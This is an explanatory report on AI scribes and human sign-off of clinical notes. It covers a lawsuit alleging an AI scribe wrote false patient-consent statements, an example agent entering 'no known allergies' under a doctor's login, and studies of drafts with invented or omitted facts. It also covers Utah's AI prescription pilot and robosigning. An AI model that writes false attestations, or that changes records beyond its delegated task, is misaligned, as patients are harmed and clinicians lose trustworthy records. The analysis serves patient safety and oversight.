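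A senior doctor has more reason to rely on a resident's note than on an AI scribe's. The resident has examined the patient, can answer questions about the note and has a professional reputation to lose. An AI scribe works only from what the microphone picked up. A doctor signing an AI draft should therefore check it at least as thoroughly as she would a resident's note, even if the AI writes more fluently.

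### Why a disclaimer offers little protection

Some doctors add a line such as "Drafted with AI and may contain errors", as many did with dictation software. Lawyers generally doubt that the line protects the signer, because a doctor cannot release herself from her duties to a patient by adding a disclaimer. The patient never agreed to accept the risk of errors and may not see the line until after an error has caused harm.

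The line may even help the patient's lawyer, because it shows that the doctor knew the software made mistakes and signed anyway. It is also hard to reconcile with an attestation that the same record is "true, accurate and complete".

A clinician who later reads "allergies: not checked" knows to confirm the patient's allergies before prescribing, and so has a chance to prevent the injury. That is a reason to write it, even though a doctor might worry that documenting an omission would be just as damaging in court. A general disclaimer applies equally to all 400 words of the note, so the next clinician can't tell from it which fact to confirm.

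### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Software can also write the attestation itself, including statements about what people said or did. A lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, alleges that this happened. Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed the case in San Diego County Superior Court in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also alleges that a Sharp clinic used an AI scribe made by Abridge to record a July appointment without his consent. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

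Saucedo says he found out by reading his own visit notes. KPBS (2025), San Diego's public broadcaster, also reports a claim that Abridge wrote into charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even where the patient says this never happened.

Saucedo wants damages, a correction to his records and permission to represent other patients in a class action. The complaint cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026.

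Whatever the court decides, a template that prints "the patient consented to recording" in every note will produce a false statement each time staff forget to ask. The doctor who signs the note endorses that statement, and the chart then seems to contain evidence of a conversation that never took place. In most disputes about consent, the chart is the first document anyone would check.

A clinic can avoid this by leaving the consent line blank until a named staff member records the patient's answer. If the patient repeats their consent once the recording starts, the software could also link the line to that moment in the audio. The software should not generate the line just because a recording exists.

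### AI agents with a doctor's login

The easiest way to let an AI agent write to the record is to have it use a clinician's account, as many human scribes have done. The alternative is to give the agent its own account and record who authorised it to do what.

| | Doctor's login | Separate identity with recorded delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the audit log | The doctor | The agent |
| Permissions | Everything the doctor can do, possibly including signing | Only the listed tasks |
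| Stopping the agent | May lock the doctor out too | Disable one account |
| Finding its entries after a fault | Someone must separate them from the doctor's | One search |

In the penicillin example, the agent changed the allergy list at 19:42. If it had used the doctor's login, the audit log would show that she entered "no known allergies" herself that evening, hours after signing the note. The second doctor could reasonably conclude that the first had rechecked and confirmed that the patient had no known allergies. In the records it covers, Part 11 prohibits sharing a signature this way because each electronic signature must belong to one individual.

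OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, distinguishes the two approaches in its rules for exchanging access tokens. In impersonation, the software becomes indistinguishable from the user. In delegation, the token identifies both the user and the software acting for them, so a log can record both. A delegation for the list-keeping agent might include the following details.

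| Detail | Penicillin example |
|---|---|
| Who gave the authority | The clinic's medical director |
| Who received it | List-keeping agent, version 2.4.1 |
| Permitted task | Add allergies and medicines from signed notes |
| Limits | May not delete an allergy or enter "no known allergies" |
| Who handles problems | Dr B |
| Period | 1 October to 31 December 2026 |

The medical director appears here because the clinic, not the doctor who saw the patient, switched the agent on. The limits would have prevented the false entry. An agent that can only add allergies may clutter the list, but an extra entry is usually less dangerous than a missing one.

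If the agent has a separate identity and the log shows only "list-keeping agent", staff may feel that nobody is responsible for the entry. The delegation therefore has to name a person. The record should also distinguish between authorising an agent and approving an entry. The medical director agreed in October that the agent could update lists, but she knew nothing about this patient, so listing her as the signer of the allergy entry would be as misleading as listing the doctor.

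### The Linux kernel's rule

Software developers separate credit from responsibility. Every change to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, prohibits AI agents from adding that line because only humans can legally make the certification.

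The AI gets a separate credit. The fuller text of the Linux kernel documentation asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the agent and the version of the model. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A clinical equivalent might look like this:

```
Drafted-by: ExampleScribe:4.2
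Signed-off-by: Dr A
```

The kernel's developers also solved the version problem by keeping the code in Git, which identifies each saved change by a hash. The hash covers both the code and the message containing the sign-off, so nobody can alter either without changing the hash.

The rule came from a meeting of senior kernel developers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must answer for every change, that contributors should disclose their tools and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who wrote up the consensus, did not commit to enforcing it. The policy depends largely on honesty, because a contributor who omits the "Assisted-by" line may never be caught.

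The comparison with medicine has limits. The original sign-off concerned the right to submit code, not whether the code worked. Other developers can also read and test a change before it reaches users, whereas a doctor's signature is often the last check on a note. But the rule shows that crediting an AI by name and version does not have to weaken a person's responsibility for the result.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

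Utah is testing what happens when a doctor's name stays on a document but individual approval is gradually withdrawn. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The service started in January 2026. The published copy of the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is signed despite the word "draft" in its title.

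A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and decides whether to renew the prescription. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass unclear cases to a doctor.

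The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor | What the doctor's name can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | A doctor approved this renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | A doctor will review this renewal |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% | A doctor oversees the system |

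The pilot has moved more slowly than this. Seven months after launch it was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so a doctor was approving each renewal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. The state has since made phase one harder to leave, requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines and state approval of the move. The original term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended it.

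Fierce Healthcare's figures for the first five months give some idea of what prior approval adds. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the information the AI had gathered, so this was not an independent check of the patient's condition. Even so, about one renewal in eleven could reach the pharmacy in phase two before a doctor asked for more information, a request that would have held the renewal back in phase one.

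In every phase, the person on record as responsible is a licensed doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each prescription is issued under the licence and national provider number of a physician, who is the "prescriber of record". That physician approves renewals either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A doctor can therefore count as having approved a prescription for a patient she has never heard of.

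Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division also will not discipline a provider whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient or other clinicians. On a natural reading, this would not cover mistakes a doctor makes when reviewing a renewal in phase one, because she is then more than the named prescriber. The protection matters most in phase three, when most renewals will have a named prescriber who did nothing else. The state's assurance that professional licensing standards are "untouched" is hard to reconcile with this clause.

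Patients keep their right to sue, and companies in the programme must carry insurance against harm caused by the AI. Doctronic's public terms nevertheless stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, on the grounds that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement. The office's current rules forbid companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

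In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answer is reasonable for phase one, but it will no longer be convincing once the AI starts issuing renewals before a doctor reviews them.

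The pilot does better at disclosing the AI's role. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, identify each AI-generated renewal to the pharmacist and log every decision the system makes. But the patient's usual doctor gets no alert about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it appears in the Surescripts history that her software can retrieve. The agreement also exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that providers must keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

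A pharmacist outside Utah may not know whether to fill such a prescription. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether it is valid in states that have not recognised AI prescribing, and whether those states' legal definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI. The pharmacy's software may accept the prescription because it has a doctor's name on it, but the name doesn't answer either question. Stating on the prescription what the signature means, as Part 11 requires for other records, would at least show the pharmacist whether the doctor reviewed this renewal or only supervises the system.

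Utah has since gone beyond renewals. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions before a doctor reviews them, with reviews done daily. A Doctronic renewal continues a treatment that a clinician once chose for that patient, but in Nolla's second stage the prescriber of record may first learn of the patient after the pharmacy has dispensed the medicine.

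## How well people check AI drafts before signing

A doctor's approval of an AI draft protects the patient only if the doctor notices its errors. Most AI drafts contain something a careful reader would correct, and a smaller number contain an error that could seriously harm someone. Doctors fix many of these errors, but in the most direct test they missed two out of three. No published study appears to have compared AI scribes' drafts and signed notes with the recordings to count how many errors remain after signing.

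### How many drafts contain errors

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. The consultations were 57 recordings of British primary care appointments with actors as patients, 45 US clinic visits and 40 scripts written for the study. One product produced two versions of each note, and the study had 565 drafts in total.

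A language model searched every draft for possible errors. It flagged 13,678 and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained came from 177 drafts, or 31.3% of the drafts searched.

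The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that draft might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another draft halved a paracetamol dose. Drafts from two of the products described physical examinations, although the consultations were by telephone.

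The scribes had no access to patient records. Access might have prevented some of the invented names, sexes and dates, and excluding all of these lowers the share of faulty drafts to 24.8%.

The rate depends even more on how strictly the reviewer counts. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing the same suggested errors in 115 of the drafts. The lenient instruction was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the item corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

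| Reviewer and instruction | Suggested errors accepted | Drafts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

None of these is the true rate, because each depends on what counts as an error. The 31.3% figure counts errors that survived a hostile review, but almost every draft needed some correction by the standard of an ordinary reading before signing. Clinicians may be closer to the lenient end in accepting suggested errors. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The two also accepted all 13 rejected suggestions that the researchers had mixed in. A clinic that asks a supplier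 for an error rate should therefore also ask how the supplier counted errors.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which 31 volunteer doctors rated 356 drafts of notes on their own visits. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error graded 4 or 5, meaning a serious or imminent risk. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

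If the same rate applied to all 7,545 AI-drafted notes in the pilot, about 400 would have contained such an error. The true number could be higher, because the doctors relied on their memory of the visit rather than a recording, and any errors they missed weren't counted. At least one error graded 1 or above appeared in 32% of the drafts. That is close to the 31.3% in *One note in three*, but the methods differ too much for either figure to confirm the other.

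The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined tests from the province's process for approving AI scribes that doctors could buy. Evaluators had noted wrong, invented or missing information in notes from most of the 20 approved suppliers. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated conversations and that all 20 products had some accuracy problem.

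Twelve of the 20 AI scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Nine made up information or added steps to the treatment plan, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Two conversations are too few to estimate an error rate for any one product, but they show that changing supplier would not remove the need to check.

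Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, and it is unclear whether AI scribes make more. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's comparison, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes of the same visits. In a comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues, AI omitted less than clinicians did but invented more. AI can also reduce copying, an older problem. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found copied text in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of conventional ones across 14 US emergency departments. These error rates are a much stronger reason to find out how well signers check notes than to go back to typing them.

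### What signers miss

Governments already rely on clinicians to check AI drafts. Responding to the Ontario audit, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. Fox and colleagues point out that this classification depends on the clinician's review.

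PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the clearest test of such a review, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors left 66.6% of the faulty drafts uncorrected. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

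Doctors might catch more errors in practice than in a simulation. A doctor signing a visit note can compare the draft with what she remembers of the visit, and she has more at stake with her own patients. But she may also have less time. The result is good evidence that doctors can overlook most errors in fluent drafts, but it is weaker evidence for the exact figure of two thirds, because only 20 doctors took part and each reviewed four faulty replies.

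One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors using AI for diagnosis. People who read scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice, so a general course on the limits of AI may not protect patients.

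Sánchez rates this evidence as limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs. The same review describes a large Swedish screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A tool can improve results overall and still mislead its users in the cases it gets wrong. Reviewing a note is also a different task from reading a scan, although the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice influenced doctors to a similar degree whether they thought it came from AI or a colleague.

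Better drafts could make automation bias worse. O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. Participants at a workshop held by the British medicines regulator also worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts may understandably skim the next one and miss a wrong allergy.

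Patients sometimes notice errors that professionals missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts from the public, several of which described such errors. One patient, who also worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. The service told the patient it was a typo and eventually corrected it.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of Healthwatch England's cases. In one, an AI scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. In another, the scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

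These stories show that errors get past the people responsible for checking, but not how common such errors are, because people chose whether to send them in. Healthwatch England also commissioned a survey of 4,039 adults, in which 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the text. A clinic that makes that commitment needs a way to tell whether its staff keep it.

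### Why editing is a poor measure of checking

Software can easily count how many words a doctor changes, and Taylor and colleagues propose tracking this figure to spot falling vigilance. In the UC Davis pilot, the supplier calculated the share of words that doctors changed in 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and doctors left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

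UC Davis doctors had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so an unedited note is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. A doctor who reads a correct draft closely and leaves it alone changes 0% of the text, the same as one who signs without reading.

Heavy editing can be just as misleading. In the penicillin example, correcting "no known allergies" to "allergic to penicillin" would have changed three words out of 400, or 0.75%. If the doctor had instead shortened the history and rewritten it in her usual style, she might have changed 80 words, or 20%, and the note would have looked far better checked even though the false allergy line was still there.

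Interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, confirm that people edit AI drafts for many reasons. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups the reasons as follows.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Professional style and easier reading | 26 |
| Detail their specialty needs | 25 |
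| Billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Accuracy of the record | 17 |

The categories overlap, since a missing detail can also make a note inaccurate. Still, many of the edits had little to do with catching mistakes. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. A neurosurgeon adds the number of weeks of physiotherapy a patient has tried, because insurers want it before they approve an operation. Other clinicians described correcting serious errors, including a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history.

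In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same team coded 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Some edits changed the meaning completely. For example, one clinician replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction.

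This is encouraging evidence that clinicians pay attention to clinical content as well as wording. But the study's diagnosis edits include changes that only make a correct statement more precise, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were right. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study cannot show how many errors clinicians left uncorrected.

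Editing time has similar problems. In the emergency departments, Kashiouris and colleagues found no difference in active editing time between the same clinician's AI-assisted and conventional notes, although clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. They may have used the time saved on typing to read the draft.

A long time on the timer does not prove that a doctor checked the draft. The timer starts at the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft appears, and it excludes any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. A doctor who reads a whole draft without touching the mouse and then signs it would record almost no time, while one who spends three minutes adjusting the formatting would appear diligent. A very short time can still show that someone could not have read the note, as with the doctor who signed 400 words after 40 seconds.

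### Why omissions are hardest to see

An omission is harder to notice than a wrong dose, because the doctor has to remember something that is not on the screen. Omissions were the most common error in the UC Davis drafts, affecting 18% of them, compared with 11.5% for invented content. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. Checking each sentence of that draft against the transcript would not have exposed the gap, since the sentences could all have been accurate.

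Doctors' memory of a visit also fades before they sign the note. In Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, doctors signed a median of 23 hours after receiving the corrected text. By then, a doctor may have seen another 20 patients. She can probably still recognise a statement that sounds wrong, but she is less likely to recall unprompted that someone mentioned a second allergy.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an omission. A note is supposed to leave some things out, so someone has to judge whether a missing detail mattered. The strict AI reviewers in Fox and colleagues' study upheld 24.6% of suspected inventions but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 suspected omissions that they rejected, they rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That may satisfy a reviewer who searches the whole note, but a doctor who reads only the allergy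 section would miss an allergy recorded only in the history.

This partly explains why published studies differ so much. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in *One note in three*, but 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier studies with human reviewers. When Fox and colleagues counted the share of notes with at least one omission, as the UC Davis study did, they got 15.4%, close to the 18% at UC Davis.

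The UC Davis doctors may have found so many omissions because the survey asked them directly whether the draft left out anything they would have included. Someone told only to "review the note" doesn't have to consider that question. Asking it takes little effort, but no one has tested whether it helps doctors find more omissions.

### How many errors review removes

The most optimistic figure for human review comes from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the share of dictated notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. The number of such notes fell by 121, but transcriptionists did most of the correcting, and doctors accounted for only 15 of the 121.

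The doctors' review still reduced clinically significant errors by 49%, from 41 in the transcriptionists' version to 21 in the signed one. Errors of all kinds fell by only 29%, from 461 to 328, so the doctors seem to have been better at removing mistakes that mattered than trivial ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors do check drafts before signing them.

Doctors who sign AI drafts may do better or worse than that. The transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors, so doctors reviewing a rougher text might catch a larger share. But doctors checking an AI draft also have to look for missing and invented facts as well as misheard words.

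Doctors removed about half of the significant errors in the dictation study and corrected a third of the faulty drafts in the message simulation. The tasks differed, but neither result supports a safety plan that assumes the signer will catch nearly everything.

### Which aids have evidence behind them

Researchers and suppliers have proposed several ways to make checking easier. Most published evidence is about what the software can do, and very little is about whether it helps signers catch more errors.

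| Aid | What researchers have measured | Effect on errors in signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Links from sentences to the source | Users' ratings of ease and effort | Unknown |
| Flags on uncertain items | No test with signers found | Unknown |
| Required checks of high-risk fields | Where errors cluster | Unknown |
| A second AI as checker | Detection and false alarms on test notes | Unknown |

Linking each sentence to the matching part of the transcript, similar to the links in the click-to-inspect tool for AI summaries, saves the doctor from searching the whole consultation. In the penicillin example, a link from "no known allergies" might have led to the patient's remark about penicillin, or to nothing at all. Either would have warned the doctor if she had clicked the link. But she signed after 40 seconds, so she probably wouldn't have clicked it, and a better design would highlight any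 allergy statement without a source and prompt her to confirm it.

Links to the transcript have two other limits. If the speech recognition dropped the word "null", the transcript would contain the same mistake as the note, so the link should also play the audio. An omitted fact has no sentence to click on, but software could list remarks about allergies, medicines or symptoms that the note doesn't reflect.

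Speech recognition that flags uncertain clinical terms would show doctors which words to check. O'Kane and colleagues list it as a possible future development, along with automatic warnings about likely omissions. Current products can instead present a guess as fact. When a patient's name was inaudible in one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Writing "name inaudible" would have been more useful and much easier to correct.

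Flags could also do harm if doctors read only the highlighted words and assume the rest is correct. A model may assign high confidence to a false statement, particularly if the transcript it used was wrong. A hospital should check how many serious errors occur in unflagged text before it uses flags.

Required checks take the opposite approach and direct the doctor to the same few items every time, however confident the software is. In their study of edits, Guo and colleagues argue that training should replace the general instruction to "review the draft" with a routine that covers medicines and doses, tests, patient identifiers and how certain each diagnosis is. Fox and colleagues recommend reading five places closely:

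- allergies and medicines
- examinations that may not have happened
- the patient's name and sex, if the record has not already supplied them
- the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud
- plans that the note presents as already done

The census data suggest that such a list could be short and useful. Of the 295 high-importance findings the researchers could group, 239 (81%) belonged to groups in these five areas. The list came from the same data, so it would probably fit another product less well, and some findings are repeats of a single error. Even so, a doctor with only a minute would do better to check these items than to skim the whole note.

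A required check works only if the doctor has to compare the draft with something. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy think tank, discusses having clinicians confirm that they reviewed an AI note before it becomes final. A single checkbox for the whole note would give the doctor in the penicillin example nothing new to compare it with. Asking her "What allergies did the patient report?" with the draft's answer hidden would make her recall the conversation before she saw the AI's version. That should reduce the draft's influence on her answer, but it would take longer and is untested.

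A second AI can compare the note with the transcript before the doctor opens it. In a companion study reported by Fox and colleagues, AI judges tried to tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a note contained added or altered content. They scored between 0.50 and 0.63 when content was missing, which is also the kind of error signers are worst at catching.

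Checking works better when the AI first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Another caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, and 58.9% of the omissions graded critical, but wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. If the second version performed equally well in a clinic where 154 of every 1,000 drafts omitted something important, it would flag 57 of those drafts and miss 97. It would also flag about 52 drafts with nothing missing, so roughly half of its warnings would be right. A clinic would have to measure its own rates, because Fox and colleagues found that the settings did not carry over from the test notes to the commercial scribes' notes.

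In the penicillin example, a second AI's chance of catching the error would depend on the form the error took. The line "no known allergies" contradicts a remark in the transcript, so a second AI would have a reasonable chance of catching it. If the scribe had left allergies out, an ordinary AI judge would do little better than guess. If the speech recognition had missed the word "penicillin", a checker that saw only the transcript and the note would find that they agreed. It would need the audio or the patient's earlier records to find the error.

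Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The search and review in *One note in three* cost about $530 for 565 notes, or a little under a dollar each, though a clinic would need privacy agreements before sending whole transcripts to outside models. How the doctor responds to a warning is a harder problem. The two clinicians who reviewed samples for Fox and colleagues judged 45 of 46 suggested errors to be real. Nearly all the suggestions may have been right, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever the AI suggested. If they did tend to accept its suggestions, a doctor could approve a mistaken correction as readily as a mistaken draft, so each warning should show the passage of the recording it relies on.

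## Signing at high volume

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day has time to read her notes. At 240 words a minute, roughly normal adult reading speed, a 400-word draft takes 100 seconds, so 20 drafts take about 33 minutes. Someone who signs for a whole clinic, an insurer or an AI agent that works through the night may have 1,000 drafts to sign each day, which would take about 28 hours to read.

### How many errors a busy signer approves

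A simple formula estimates how many faulty drafts people sign:

faulty drafts signed = volume × error rate × miss rate

In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error, and doctors in the message simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At those rates, 53 of 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error, and people would sign about 35 of those. The two rates come from different tasks, so this result illustrates the formula but does not predict what would happen in a real clinic.

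The miss rate also depends on volume, because a signer can't catch errors in drafts she hasn't read. In an eight-hour day, one person could read 288 of the 1,000 drafts. If she caught a third of the errors in those and signed the other 712 unread, she would stop about five faulty drafts and sign the other 48. A more accurate AI would lower that number, unless the clinic responded by giving each signer more drafts.

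Doctors may have less time to review notes than these figures imply. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee describes a doctor who signs in five seconds between patients. Slides by Jinoos Yazdany from the same workshop report that the average progress note had grown by about 5%, to 5,961 characters, which is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. Lee also warns that a single error in a note spreads to problem lists and registries, and that the next AI summary presents it as confirmed history.

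### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody read

US mortgage companies had a similar problem around 2010, without AI. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to foreclose on a borrower who had stopped paying. An employee usually swore in an affidavit that they had reviewed the account and personally knew what the borrower owed. Courts routinely decided these cases on the documents, without a trial, according to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the US housing department's Office of Inspector General.

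Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed documents at GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial. He testified to signing 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without looking at the supporting documents or checking the figures. Signing 400 in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. The *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) describes how fourteen staff printed the documents, filled in the blanks and stamped the names. Stephan had three days of training for the job, and his only role in foreclosures was to sign. When a lawyer showed him an affidavit he had signed ten months earlier, he did not remember it. He had worked in collections and foreclosures since 1992, so inexperience does not explain why he didn't check.

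The inspector general found the same practice, known as robosigning, at all five large mortgage companies it reviewed. At Wells Fargo, most signers checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank gave some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", although their only duty as vice president was to sign. HuffPost reported that Wells Fargo employees testified to signing up to 600 documents a day.

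Managers encouraged the speed. Employees received statistics comparing how fast they and their co-workers produced affidavits, according to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg (2012). National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that Bank of America expected staff to process as many as 50 documents an hour and that Wells Fargo cut its turnaround time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours.

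Some of the unread statements were wrong. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reports that in 36 foreclosure cases at JPMorgan Chase, investigators found records of the amount owed in only four, and three of those four amounts were inaccurate. The companies facing such allegations handled $6.4 trillion in mortgages, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010). In February 2012, the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to personally review reliable evidence before swearing to it.

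GMAC also defended documents Stephan had signed to transfer mortgages from one owner to another. A GMAC spokeswoman said that the signer of such a transfer needed proper authority but did not have to know any particular facts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Internal Doc Reveals GMAC Filed False Document in Bid to Foreclose* (2011). The distinction is reasonable, because a signature can honestly mean "the company authorises this" even when nobody has checked the contents. The affidavits were false because they claimed personal knowledge that Stephan did not have. A clinic would make the same kind of false claim if it released unread AI drafts on a template that said "reviewed by Dr A".

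### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were refusing payment without opening patients' files. Cigna's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness, and marked mismatches for denial. A Cigna doctor then signed the denials in batches, which one former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

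According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that, so the change would save money only if doctors did not review the files.

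The signers would have heard about few of their mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

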